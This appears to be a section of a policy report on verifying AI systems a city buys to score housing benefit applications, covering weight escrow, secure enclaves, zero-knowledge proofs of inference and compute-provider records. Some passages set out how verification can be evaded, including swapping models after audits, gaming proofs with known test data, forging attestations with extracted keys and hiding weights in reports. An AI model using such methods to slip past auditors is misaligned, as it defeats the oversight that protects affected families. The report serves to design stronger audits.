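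Cities could gain bargaining power by buying together. If 100 cities with the same needs made a joint purchase, the developer in this example would stand to lose €500,000 a year instead of €5,000. That still might not persuade a very large developer, but it could matter a great deal to the vendor, which could look for a more cooperative model supplier. Joint buyers can also share the cost of lawyers and auditors. However, they would have to agree on their requirements first, and if they all chose the same system, one fault could affect people in all 100 cities.

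The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them, such as the city's vendor, information about the models' capabilities and limitations. The city can require its vendor to pass on whatever the vendor is allowed to share. But the act lets developers protect their trade secrets, and the information can't replace an independent test because it comes from the developer.

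If the developer won't accept an audit, the city could ask for a system built on an open-weight model, which the city's auditor could download and examine. That might mean accepting a less capable model, though a benefits system may not need the best one. Otherwise, the contract can require the vendor to name the exact model version, record it with each decision, and let the city leave without penalty if the developer withdraws or replaces it. The auditor could then test the complete system and report that no independent party had examined the underlying model.

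## Model weights held in escrow

The city could preserve past versions of the benefits system by making the vendor deposit a copy of each in escrow with a third party, who would open it only under agreed conditions.

Companies have long bought escrow for ordinary software, and some firms now sell it for AI. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?*, a page advertising an AI escrow service, describes deposits that include model weights, prompts, training data and settings. The customer receives them if, for example, the vendor goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the system. This keeps the customer's business running. But an auditor who wants to know why the system flagged a family in March needs access while the vendor is still in business, and perhaps against its wishes.

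Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for putting an advanced model in escrow for auditors. Among the nearest proposals, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", in which chips encrypt a model's weights during training, and the model can't run outside approved facilities unless an oversight body grants a key. *Position* (2025) proposes requiring leading labs to release small "analog" models for outsiders to study instead of the full-size ones. Anyone designing an escrow for audits would have to borrow mostly from commercial escrow and the rules for voting and gambling machines.

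### From deposit to examination

For the city's system, the arrangement might work like this:

1. The vendor deposits the weights, the code that runs them, the system prompt, the filters, the cut-off score and the database of regulations.
2. The custodian, meaning whoever holds the deposit, runs the system on its own machines to check that it works.
3. The custodian computes a hash of every file and gives the city and the vendor a signed, dated list.
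4. The custodian encrypts the deposit and stores it offline.
5. If an agreed trigger occurs, such as a serious incident or a regulator's order, the custodian opens the deposit.
6. The auditor examines the system on the custodian's machines and takes away only the results.
7. The vendor deposits each new version before the city starts using it, and the custodian keeps the old ones.

The custodian has to run the system because a deposit can look complete and still be useless. Codekeeper's lowest level of checking uses automated scans to confirm that the files are present and intact, while at the highest level engineers try to rebuild the system and run it in isolation. Codekeeper warns that a deposit could pass the file checks and still fail because some weights are missing or the system relies on data that nobody deposited. That is plausible, but Codekeeper sells the tests, and there seem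 to be no independent figures on how often deposits fail.

The deposit could also harm the custodian's machines. *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026) notes that a model package can contain programs as well as numbers, and that some file formats can run hidden code when loaded. The custodian could require a format such as Safetensors, which stores only the numbers, and scan everything else before running it. Microsoft's Azure already has similar requirements for models customers import from Hugging Face.

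A deposit that runs might still be the wrong version. To check, the city could give the custodian 500 applications that the live system had recently scored, without telling the vendor which ones. If the deposited copy gave clearly different scores, the vendor would need to explain the difference.

The encryption key could be split among the vendor, the custodian and a regulator, so that any two of them could open the deposit together. The custodian couldn't then open it alone, but the custodian and the regulator could open it without the vendor's consent.

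An auditor would have more freedom with an escrowed copy of the model than on the vendor's servers. The vendor wouldn't see the auditor's queries, so it couldn't prepare answers to them, and it couldn't withdraw access halfway through. The auditor could fine-tune the copy, read its activations, and rerun a version that the vendor had since replaced.

### Voting machines in North Carolina

Some US states require escrow for the software in voting machines. The North Carolina General Assembly's *GS 163-165.9A* requires a vendor to deposit its source code, the finished program, the scripts used to build the program from the code, full documentation and a list of the programmers. An independent agent approved by the State Board of Elections holds the deposit. The vendor's chief executive must swear that the deposit matches the software in use and ensure that it continues to match. Wilful violations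 are a felony, and so is putting different source code into a working system without notice. The board can also impose civil penalties of up to $100,000 per violation.

North Carolina's *GS 163-165.7* requires the state elections board to review a voting system's source code, or have an independent expert do so, before certifying the system. The state's technology department, the county buying the system and the chairs of recognised political parties can also examine the material in escrow. Each can send up to three people, but not a competitor of the vendor. If the vendor goes bankrupt or fails to maintain the software, the escrow agent gives the source code to the county.

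In 2003 an audit in California found that Diebold, then a major maker of voting machines, had installed unapproved software in all 17 counties that used its equipment. Two years later Diebold pulled out of North Carolina instead of complying with the escrow law. It objected, among other things, that it couldn't deposit code belonging to other companies, such as Microsoft's Windows. The city's vendor would have the same problem if it rented a general-purpose model from another company, because it wouldn't have the weights.

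### The recount in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's escrow law gives outsiders access to vote-counting code only if there is a recount. According to the text published by the Wisconsin Legislature, vendors must deposit the code with the state elections commission and update it within ten days of any change. The commission's rules must include a check that the deposited code matches the instructions the machines use. Each party to a recount can send people to examine the code, provided they sign a confidentiality agreement.

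Jill Stein, the Green Party's presidential candidate, asked for access to the voting software's code in December 2016, during a recount of Wisconsin's votes. The Wisconsin Elections Commission certified the recount that month but took until March 2018 to decide how her campaign could examine the code. Its decision, *Jill Stein Campaign Request for Access to Software Components*, shows how much the law had left open.

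The commission first hired an accredited testing laboratory to pick out the code that recorded and counted votes. The campaign wanted to spend 145 person-weeks searching that code for security weaknesses. The two vendors, Election Systems & Software and Dominion, proposed that the campaign run test ballots and read the machines' logs without seeing any source code.

The commission rejected both plans. It gave 12 people three weeks to run test ballots and read the code on a screen, with automated tools to help them find suspicious passages. They couldn't test the code itself or look for ways to break into it, and the vendors could watch them work. Each side had to pay its own costs.

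The vendors then went to court over what the reviewers could say in public. Election Systems & Software wanted to stop them from disclosing any opinion based on the code. In *Dominion Voting Sys., Inc. v. Wis. Elections Comm'n* (2020), decided more than three years after the recount, the Wisconsin Court of Appeals held that reviewers had to keep the code secret but could publish their opinions of it, as Hamilton Consulting explains. During the case, *Review of Wisconsin voting machines could be made public*, an Associated Press story in The Western Journal, reported that nobody had yet scheduled the review. It is unclear whether the review ever took place.

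Wisconsin had another way to check the result. In the recount, officials counted about 58% of the ballots by hand and found no tampering or systematic machine failure. The Associated Press (2025) reported that a state audit after the 2024 election found no vote that the machines had counted incorrectly, altered or missed. These checks depend on paper ballots. The city has no check as good, because it learns whether a flag was right only when somebody investigates the family.

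An escrow agreement for AI should specify who can examine the deposit, with which tools, for how long, and what they can publish. It should also let the examination go ahead during a dispute over publication. Otherwise, a vendor could delay an audit until its findings no longer mattered.

### Slot machines in Nevada

Gambling regulators also check machines after installation. Nevada's Gaming Control Board examines a game's software before casinos can offer it to the public. Its inspectors can later visit a casino, compute a fingerprint of the program in a slot machine, and compare it with the approved version's. Because inspectors pick a machine that customers are using, the manufacturer can't easily substitute another one.

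This system relies on honest inspectors. In the early 1990s Ron Harris, a programmer who looked for flaws in game software for the board, used his access to source code to rig slot machines. He also worked out how to predict the winning numbers in electronic keno, a lottery-like game. His scheme ended in 1995, when an accomplice won $100,000 at an Atlantic City casino and the staff became suspicious. A hash check couldn't have exposed the keno fraud, because Harris hadn't changed the game. The custodian of an AI model would also have to watch its own staff. A matching hash wouldn't show that the approved version was free of flaws.

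### Size, cost and skill

Storing a large model is much easier than running it. A model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The vendor could send it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours.

To run the model, the custodian has to load its weights into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. If each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, the weights alone fill 25 chips. Accelerators often come in servers of eight, so the custodian would need four servers, or 32 chips. The spare 560 gigabytes would hold the intermediate results produced as the model runs. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, a 30-day examination would cost about $69,000.

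Storing each parameter in one byte instead of two would halve the memory needed for the weights. But compression can change a model's answers, so the custodian should run the version the vendor serves to users. The city's vendor may use a far smaller model. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and fits on a single chip.

Codekeeper's *AI escrow* lists prices from $599 a month, or about $7,200 a year. The city could probably afford that, but the starting price may not cover a full rebuild test, let alone an audit. A custodian of frontier models would need much tighter security and would charge more. A regulator could keep the custodian independent of any one vendor by choosing it and funding it with fees from all vendors.

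Skilled people may be harder to find than money. Wisconsin's commission needed an outside laboratory to sort through voting software that people had written line by line. A language model's weights aren't written by people, and few public bodies employ anyone who can examine them. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that CAISI's budget of $15 million is too small to assess models systematically. Third Way is campaigning for mandatory testing, so it has reason to stress the shortage, but $15 million isn't much for a body that would need to rent large numbers of chips and compete with AI companies for staff. A custodian could limit itself to storing and running the models and leave the analysis to visiting auditors.

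### A second copy to steal

Vendors' strongest objection is that escrow would give thieves another target. Suppose the vendor has a 1% chance each year of having the weights stolen. Adding an equally secure custodian would raise the total risk to about 2%. If the custodian's own risk were 5%, the total would be about 6%, mostly from the escrow. Nobody has measured these risks, but a custodian with weaker security than the vendor's would make theft more likely.

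Most deposits would never need to leave offline storage, where a thief would have to get into the building and obtain two parts of the key. The weights would be most exposed during an examination, when the custodian has to decrypt them. The custodian could then limit the building's outbound connection to one megabit per second. At that speed, a thief would need about 185 days to send out 2 terabytes, while an auditor could still send a report in seconds.

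Auditors might also try to steal the weights. Secure enclaves, which *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) proposes for regulators, could let auditors test a model without being able to read its weights. But *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) says it is unclear how well such audits would withstand an auditor's attempts to extract the weights. These precautions may be enough for the city's vendor, but a leading developer could reasonably ask to see them work on less valuable models first.

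### Outdated and incomplete deposits

Frequent updates can make a deposit useless for understanding current decisions. If the city handles 50,000 applications a year, Wisconsin's ten-day allowance would let the vendor score almost 1,400 of them with a version the custodian didn't have.

In *The Path to Multi-Cloud*, engineers at Slack, the workplace messaging company, describe running Anthropic's models from 2023 in what they call an escrow VPC, a closed-off section of Amazon's cloud. This kept the weights hidden from Slack and Slack's data hidden from Anthropic. In 2024 Slack began moving to Bedrock, Amazon's main service for running other companies' models, because new models often arrived there weeks or months before they reached the escrow VPC.

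The delay came from Amazon putting most of its effort into Bedrock, not from the escrow itself. Still, it suggests that a copy kept apart from the main service can easily become a low priority. To address this, Codekeeper copies changes automatically every day. The city could go further and refuse to use a new version until the custodian had confirmed the deposit, though urgent security fixes would need an exception. If only the prompt or the cut-off score had changed, the vendor would need to send just a few kilobytes.

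Even an up-to-date deposit doesn't reproduce the whole service. The city's system queries the tax register, and a family's record there may have changed since the system flagged them. To rerun an old decision, the auditor also needs the data the register returned at the time, from the city's logs.

Rerunning past cases works less well for an AI agent that chooses what to look up. If the agent looks up something different when the auditor reruns the case, there is no saved answer to return. The custodian could build imitation tools, but the auditor would then be testing the model in an artificial setting. Escrow is therefore most useful for systems that follow a fixed series of steps, as many benefits systems probably do.

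### Whether users get the deposited model

The vendor could deposit one model and serve another, and the hash of the deposit would still match the custodian's list. An AI vendor can replace the model on its own servers in minutes. North Carolina's voting machines are easier to check because the law bans connecting them to any network and officials can examine the machines themselves.

The auditor can at least compare the deposited copy with the live service, using the statistical tests that researchers have developed for open models. A sworn statement from the chief executive, as in North Carolina, would add a personal risk for anyone who ordered a substitution, but the auditor would still be relying on the vendor's word.

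A compute provider, which rents out servers, could do a more direct check. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) proposes one for a public trust that supplies training data and wants to know that a developer has used no other data. The trust would give the provider a hash of the approved weights, and the provider would compare it with the hash of the file the developer wanted to run. If the two differed, the provider would refuse to deploy the file and alert the trust. An escrow custodian could give the provider a hash of the weights for the city's system, but would also need to include hashes of the prompt, filters and cut-off score. The method fails if the developer runs the model on its own hardware.

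### Choosing a custodian

A government body, a non-profit or a compute provider could hold the deposit.

| Custodian | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Government body | A law can give it the power to demand deposits and open them | It may want the models for its own purposes, and foreign vendors may not trust it |
| Non-profit | It has no competing product and no intelligence service | It would have to build costly security, perhaps with vendors' money |
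| Compute provider | It already stores and runs many models | It earns money from vendors and may own part of them |

Compute providers already do something close to this for commercial reasons. Slack has called Amazon's cloud business, AWS, a "trusted broker" between the company that owns a model and the customer that uses it. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that each developer's models run in a dedicated account that the developer can't access. AWS set this up to protect customers' data, but it also prevents a developer from logging in and swapping the model. If the provider set aside the copy it was already serving, the deposit would be up to date and thieves wouldn't gain another site to attack.

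Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and a cloud company may not want to upset one of its largest customers by opening a deposit. It would be better for the compute provider to store the encrypted files while a public body holds part of the key and decides when a trigger has occurred. For a vendor that owns its data centres, a government facility may be the only credible choice, because few non-profits could protect a frontier model from a foreign intelligence service.

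### Keeping a description instead

A registry avoids the risk of theft by holding information about models rather than the models themselves. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that national governments require developers to register frontier models before release. Each entry would include the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, a general description of its architecture, and the results of the developer's own tests. Developers would have to confirm or correct their entries twice a year.

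The proposal relies mainly on customers for enforcement. Before using a model covered by the rules, businesses would have to check that it was registered, so a developer that did not register would risk losing sales. Developers could also face fines based on their turnover. McKernon and colleagues want governments to run the registry themselves, with little outsourcing, so that officials build technical knowledge.

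Governments already have simpler registries. New York City began listing its agencies' algorithmic tools after a mayoral order in 2019. China requires providers of certain algorithms to file basic details and a self-assessment within ten days of publication. McKernon and colleagues describe the EU's register of high-risk systems as mainly a contact directory.

A registry costs far less than escrow and can cover many more models. The city could look up which model it was using and whom to contact about a problem. But the developer writes the entry, and an auditor can't rerun the tests from it, so a false result could stay there until someone tested the model independently.

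Governments could make a registry more useful by adding a hash of each version's weights. If a regulator later demanded the version used in March, it could use the hash to check that the company had handed over the registered file. The hash would not help if the company had deleted the file. That risk may be acceptable for most models, and governments could reserve full escrow for systems whose past decisions people may need to challenge, such as the city's.

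## Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs

An escrow custodian holds a full copy of the vendor's model, which gives thieves a second target. An auditor can avoid this by testing the model in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that hides code and data even from the machine's operator. Alternatively, the vendor can run the test itself and supply a mathematical proof that the answers came from the right model. Both methods keep the weights secret without requiring the auditor to trust the vendor's reported score.

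### How an enclave works

On an ordinary server, an administrator can read anything a program puts in memory. In an enclave, the processor encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only to compute with it, according to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*. The encryption keys stay inside the chip. The administrator can still switch the machine off, but shouldn't be able to read the model or alter the test.

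Outsiders also need to know which program is running, because a program in an enclave could send its data elsewhere. As the machine starts up, the chip computes a hash of each piece of software it loads and combines these into a measurement. It then signs the measurement with a secret key, producing an attestation. As Gloria Z explains in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), anyone checking the signature can trace it back to the chip maker's root key. Without that link, they could not tell whose key had signed the measurement.

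Companies also use the word "attestation" for something much weaker. RAND mentions attestations that record which uses of a model a company has approved. If a bidder offers the city attestation, the city should ask whether a chip or an employee will sign it.

### An audit inside an enclave

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit around this hardware and built a prototype. For the city's system, the audit would go roughly like this:

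| Step | What happens | What the city relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The auditor and a regulator agree on a test, and anyone can inspect the enclave's basic software | Someone competent has read the software |
| Start-up | The chip measures the software, creates an encryption key and signs an attestation | The chip maker designed the chip well and protected its signing keys |
| Loading | The vendor sends its model and the auditor sends the test, encrypted so that only the enclave can open them | The vendor has sent the model it really uses |
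| Testing | The enclave runs the test and releases only the score | The machine's operator hasn't tampered with the hardware |
| Publication | The chip signs a statement linking the score to hashes of the model and the test, which goes into a public log | Whoever runs the log doesn't remove results |

A dishonest vendor could load a well-behaved model for the test and use another one afterwards. To prevent this, Schnabl and colleagues would run the live service in an enclave too. That enclave would load only a model whose hash matched that of the audited one, and would attach an attestation to every reply. A family could then show which version had flagged them, with much stronger evidence than outsiders can get by comparing answers statistically. As with escrow, the hash would have to cover the whole system, not only the weights.

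An attestation covers only what runs inside the enclave. If the vendor's program sends each application to a general-purpose model on another company's servers, the city can confirm which program sent the request but learns nothing about the model that answered it.

### Trusting the chip maker

In the prototype, Amazon's cloud business supplied both the enclave technology and the servers, so everyone involved had to trust Amazon. Amazon has little reason to care how the city scores housing benefit applications, but it owns a stake in Anthropic and would be a less suitable choice for an audit of that company.

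An auditor can rebuild the enclave's software from its source code and check that the hashes match. There is no similar check for a finished chip, and Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with using enclaves in AI governance. An auditor who trusts a chip maker's signature is also trusting the company's engineers, its factories and any government that can give it orders.

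Schnabl and colleagues point out that running the same audit on hardware from several makers makes a false result harder to produce but puts secrets such as the model at greater risk. Suppose an attacker has an independent 2% chance of breaking into each of three makers' enclaves. The attacker would have to break into all three to forge matching results, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 100,000. But breaking into any one of them is enough to steal the model, and the chance of that is almost 6%.

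Physical access is another weakness. Researchers with access to the machine have repeatedly obtained data that an enclave should protect, and some have extracted the signing keys. Anyone with such a key could forge an attestation for a test that never ran. Chip makers can revoke a compromised key, but only once they know about it. A vendor with its own data centre has unlimited time with the hardware, so an attestation from a machine in someone else's building is better evidence.

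### What an enclave costs

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice questions, summaries and toxic requests. They report that running the model in an enclave cost about twice as much as running it on the same kind of processor without one, and 21.7 times as much as running it normally on a GPU, the kind of chip usually used for AI models.

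Their detailed prices suggest that the cost gap between the enclave and the GPU was larger than a factor of 21.7. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $0.12 on the GPU, $2.61 on a general-purpose processor (CPU) without an enclave, and $5.80 in the enclave. That factor matches the difference between the GPU and the CPU without an enclave. The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU, so the $100 test would cost about $4,800 in the enclave.

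Most of that increase comes from using a CPU, which the Amazon enclaves required. At the speeds Schnabl and colleagues measured, 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and about eight minutes on the GPU. They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. An auditor who tested only the compressed version might therefore misjudge the model people use.

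GPU enclaves avoid most of this. Schnabl and colleagues expected them to cost about five times as much as ordinary GPU inference, but that estimate now looks too high. In 2024, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that turning on the protection in Nvidia's H100 chip slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7% and barely slowed larger models. If the cloud company charged the same hourly rate, the $100 test would cost at most about $107, plus the engineers' time to set it up.

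The largest models are still difficult to test this way because they run on many chips at once. In June 2026, Gloria Z wrote that frontier models were too large for a single enclave and that GPU enclaves were less mature than CPU enclaves. The city's vendor might not have this problem, since its model may fit on one GPU.

Auditors may not have to pay for solving these problems. Apple, WhatsApp and Google already offer AI services that run in enclaves, to show users that the companies can't read their messages. Gloria Z notes that an auditor would check an attestation much as a user's app already does.

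### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A vendor can also prove its results without asking anyone to trust a chip maker. It first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the model's weights and a secret random number. Nobody can recover the weights from the commitment, and the vendor can't later claim that it was computed from different weights.

The vendor then runs the model and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the answer came from the committed weights. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) lists three requirements for such a proof: an honest vendor can always convince the person checking it, a dishonest vendor has practically no chance of doing so, and the checker learns only that the claim is true.

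To build a proof, the vendor turns each step of the calculation into equations. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) shows how this works for division. To prove that 17 divided by 5 is 3 when rounded down, the vendor supplies the remainder, 2. The equation 17 = 3 × 5 + 2 must hold, and the remainder must be smaller than 5.

A language model needs billions of these equations. The vendor encodes them as polynomials, which are expressions such as 4*x*³ + 2*x* + 7, and the checker tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree *d* (the highest power of *x*) can agree at no more than *d* points. If *d* is one million and the checker picks one of 2¹²⁴ possible points at random, a false polynomial passes with probability at most 10⁶ / 2¹²⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻³². The checker can therefore be almost certain of the result without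 repeating the calculation. The vendor has far more work to do because it must encode the whole calculation.

### Proofs for small models

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents proofs that models with secret weights reached particular scores on public benchmarks. Each proof includes a hash of the weights. A user who later doubts an answer can challenge the vendor to prove that it came from weights with the same hash. The models ranged from simple classifiers to nanoGPT, a small language model, which needed a separate proof for every token it generated.

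South and colleagues also suggest that vendors answer immediately and prove the answer later. This would suit the city, which could ask for a proof only when a family appeals. The vendor would need to keep the old weights and a record of the model's inputs.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also covered training. In their scheme, the vendor commits to its training data and proves that it trained the model on them. An auditor can then ask a question about the data or the weights, and the vendor returns the answer with a proof. They estimated the cost of several audits:

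| Audit | Model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a recommender ranks an item suspiciously low | Film recommender trained on ratings from 6,040 users | $0.42 for an estimate within 5 percentage points, $10.59 within 1 point |
| Check whether the training data include a copyrighted image | Image classifier trained on 1,020 photos of flowers | $108 |
| Find out how different training inputs would change the recommendations | Film recommender, trained twice | $8,456 |

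The more precise estimate in the first audit cost 25 times as much because it needed 14,979 samples instead of 600. Checking a proof took about ten milliseconds, but proving a single training step on one image took 47.5 to 328 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic.

A proof of training could help a customer guard against some of the hidden backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, provided the customer supplied the random numbers. It wouldn't show that the training data were sound, because a vendor could follow the procedure correctly on data chosen to mislead the model. The scheme also reveals the model's architecture, which some vendors consider a trade secret. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) aims to make proofs of training efficient enough for large language models.

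### Proofs for large language models

Proving that an answer came from a large language model used to be very slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, needed 388 seconds to prove one inference by a seven-billion-parameter model. Two systems described in November 2026 handle much larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced FlashProve, and Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented a system that proves whole replies.

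| System | Model | Proving speed | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B (7 billion parameters) | 388 seconds for one inference | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them used for each token) | About 111 tokens a second on one GPU | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion parameters) | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU | No |

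Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. At that rate, a $100 test would cost $7,000 to $9,500.

Testing the city's system might still cost very little, because running a model on one application is so cheap. By default, FlashProve checks one token of output after up to 1,024 tokens of input. If the prompt and the application fit within that limit and the model answers with a single token, each decision would take about nine seconds to prove. Proving 1,000 decisions would take 2.6 hours and cost less than $8 at $3 per GPU per hour. This is a rough estimate from a prototype that supports a different model. FlashProve can optionally check every token of a longer reply, but that check is less strict and doesn't reveal whether the provider has cut the reply short.

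Solberg estimates that a 4,096-token proof with Sable costs 6.4 cents. The proof covers every token in the reply and any random choices the model made. But each proof leaks a little information about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. If the city demanded a proof for each of its 50,000 applications a year, it would pass 19,000 in under five months. Sable is therefore better suited to open-weight models, for which the auditor only needs to know that the vendor is running the right model.

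Neither system proves the exact calculation that companies normally run. AI chips round decimal numbers, and the results can vary slightly with the order of operations, so both systems use a version of the model that works entirely in whole numbers. Solberg found that this version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the standard model 86.3% of the time. For FlashProve, the choices differed at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. The proofs would be of little use to the city unless its vendor switched to the whole-number version and the auditor tested that version.

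*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead proposes checking random parts of the ordinary calculation and allowing for rounding. If a share σ of the work is wrong and the verifier checks *k* parts, the chance of catching the vendor is 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. Twenty checks would miss the problem about once in a million times if half the work were wrong, but 36% of the time if 5% were wrong. Song's default settings tolerate errors in just under half the work, so they should expose a vendor that swaps in a cheaper model for a whole reply but might miss smaller changes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes another sampling method, which takes milliseconds but discloses some of the weights.

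*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits in which the parties won't rely on trusted hardware, and sampling for a constant stream of decisions. That seems right for the city, which could check a sample of decisions every month and ask for a full proof when a family appeals. If the parties trust the hardware, an enclave usually takes less computation.

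### Keeping the test secret as well

In the proof systems above, the vendor runs the test and therefore sees the questions. This is a problem if the questions are sensitive or the auditor wants to reuse them. A government testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon may not want to tell the vendor which steps it worries about most. But the vendor doesn't want to hand over the weights.

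An enclave can protect both sides' secrets, which is known as mutual secrecy. Multi-party computation can do the same without special hardware by letting several parties calculate a result together without showing each other their inputs. But if the parties might cheat, they have to exchange an enormous amount of data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated that training one small image classifier this way could involve transferring up to five petabytes, at a cost of $450,000. Running a test takes far less computation than training, but an enclave is still more practical for large models.

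OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has run a pilot of mutual secrecy with the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The pilot used a small model and public questions in place of the real secrets. A pilot like this can show that the software works and that lawyers on both sides will accept the arrangement, but a developer might still hesitate to use the same process for its most valuable model.

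### When a valid proof isn't enough

A vendor can produce a valid proof that its model passed a test even when the test is a poor measure of the model. Luck and colleagues showed that a vendor who knows the test data in advance can build a model that scores over 99% on the test and under 30% on new data of the same kind. They examined nine published schemes for proving that a model is accurate, fair or private, and found six at least partly vulnerable.

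The auditor can prevent this by making the vendor commit to its model first and choosing the test data afterwards. The city could use applications that arrive after the date of the commitment. Once the vendor has seen those applications, the auditor needs new ones for the next audit. Testing in an enclave would let the auditor reuse applications for longer, provided they didn't leak.

Both methods work best when the auditor knows in advance what to measure. If the citizen and non-citizen versions of 40 applications get different results, the auditor will want to read those 40 and try variations on them, but a single score doesn't show which applications they were. The auditor could instead load a more flexible program into the enclave, perhaps an AI agent that questions the model and examines its activations. The vendor would reasonably want to limit what that program could send out, because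 a long report could have parts of the weights or the system prompt hidden in it. A one-megabyte report can carry eight million bits, compared with about ten for a score between 0 and 1,000.

The vendor also has to take part, by loading its model into the enclave or computing the proof, and it chooses which systems to include. A valid proof for the benefits system gives the city no information about another model that the vendor runs elsewhere. Finding such a model would require attestation across a whole data centre, or evidence from the company that owns the machines. For its own system, the city can require cooperation in the contract and pay only for decisions that arrive with a valid attestation.

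## Compute providers as a source of evidence

Many AI companies rent computers from a compute provider, and the city's vendor may do the same to score housing benefit applications. The provider keeps its own records for billing and maintenance. A regulator with a legal order, or an auditor with the vendor's consent, could use those records to learn about the vendor's activity without relying on the vendor's files.

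### What the provider already sees

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used privacy policies, published research and interviews with six commercial providers to piece together what providers know.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | Could the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Yes, with false papers or a front company |
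| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Electricity use, network traffic | Usually | Partly, but disguising a job wastes computing power |
| How hard each chip is working | Some providers do | Partly, at a similar cost |
| Code, model, prompts, training data | No, by design | Doesn't apply |

The last row is different if the customer uses a ready-made model that the provider runs as a service, because the provider then knows which model it is running. If the city's vendor buys access this way, the provider could confirm the model's name and the date of any switch to another version.

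Even a bill for bare machines puts an upper limit on how much computation a developer did on them. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second. The chips can't have done more than about 10²⁶ operations. Chips rarely run at full speed, and at 40% of the maximum they would have done about 4 × 10²⁵. If the developer declares a training run of 10²⁵ operations, a regulator can ask what the chips were doing the rest of the time.

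The provider can often tell what kind of job a customer is running. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with heavy traffic between servers and little to or from the internet. Serving users produces a constant flow of requests and replies. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that used such signals to distinguish ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. However, the researchers who compiled the classifier's training data had mostly run the jobs themselves, under more controlled conditions than those in a commercial data centre. Even a 5% error rate is too high if each mistake leads a regulator to investigate a customer, though checking only the very largest jobs would greatly reduce the number of mistakes.

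These records could help with the completeness problem, because they show how much activity there was to document. METR's investigators at OpenAI knew that their data was missing some of the agents' activity, but they had to ask OpenAI for more. Suppose a provider's records show 5,000 chip-hours of use during an incident, and the developer's transcripts account for 4,000. The investigators would know that about a fifth of the use was unexplained, though not what it involved.

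The most useful record for the city might be a log of data transfers. If the vendor's model takes up 60 gigabytes, a transfer of that size to the vendor's servers could mean that the vendor installed a new model, or that a server restarted and reloaded the old one. A new system prompt is only a few kilobytes, so its transfer would not stand out from ordinary traffic.

### Four roles, and what became of them

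Heim and colleagues propose that providers act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. They focus on the most advanced models because only a few customers rent enough chips to train one.

A compute provider acting as a securer protects the data centre and its networks from intruders. Providers did this long before anyone proposed it as a form of AI oversight, because customers won't store confidential data on insecure machines. Heim and colleagues consider the usual measures adequate against opportunistic thieves but not against hackers working for a government.

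Record keeping is also normal practice, and providers already hand over records when a government makes an enforceable request. Attempts to make record keeping a specific duty for AI have been less successful. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the US Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The department proposed detailed rules in January 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The AGORA database of AI laws still listed the rules as unenacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, in a version based on a March 2025 copy.

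A compute provider can act as a verifier, checking what a customer says about things such as who owns it or how much computing power it used, or as an enforcer, refusing or withdrawing service. Any provider can close an account, but Heim and colleagues found that providers couldn't block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data.

US export law has done the most to push providers into these two roles. According to *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of 2025 guidance, a supplier may need a licence if it knows that a cloud company will use its chips to train AI models for Chinese customers, and it can't ignore warning signs.

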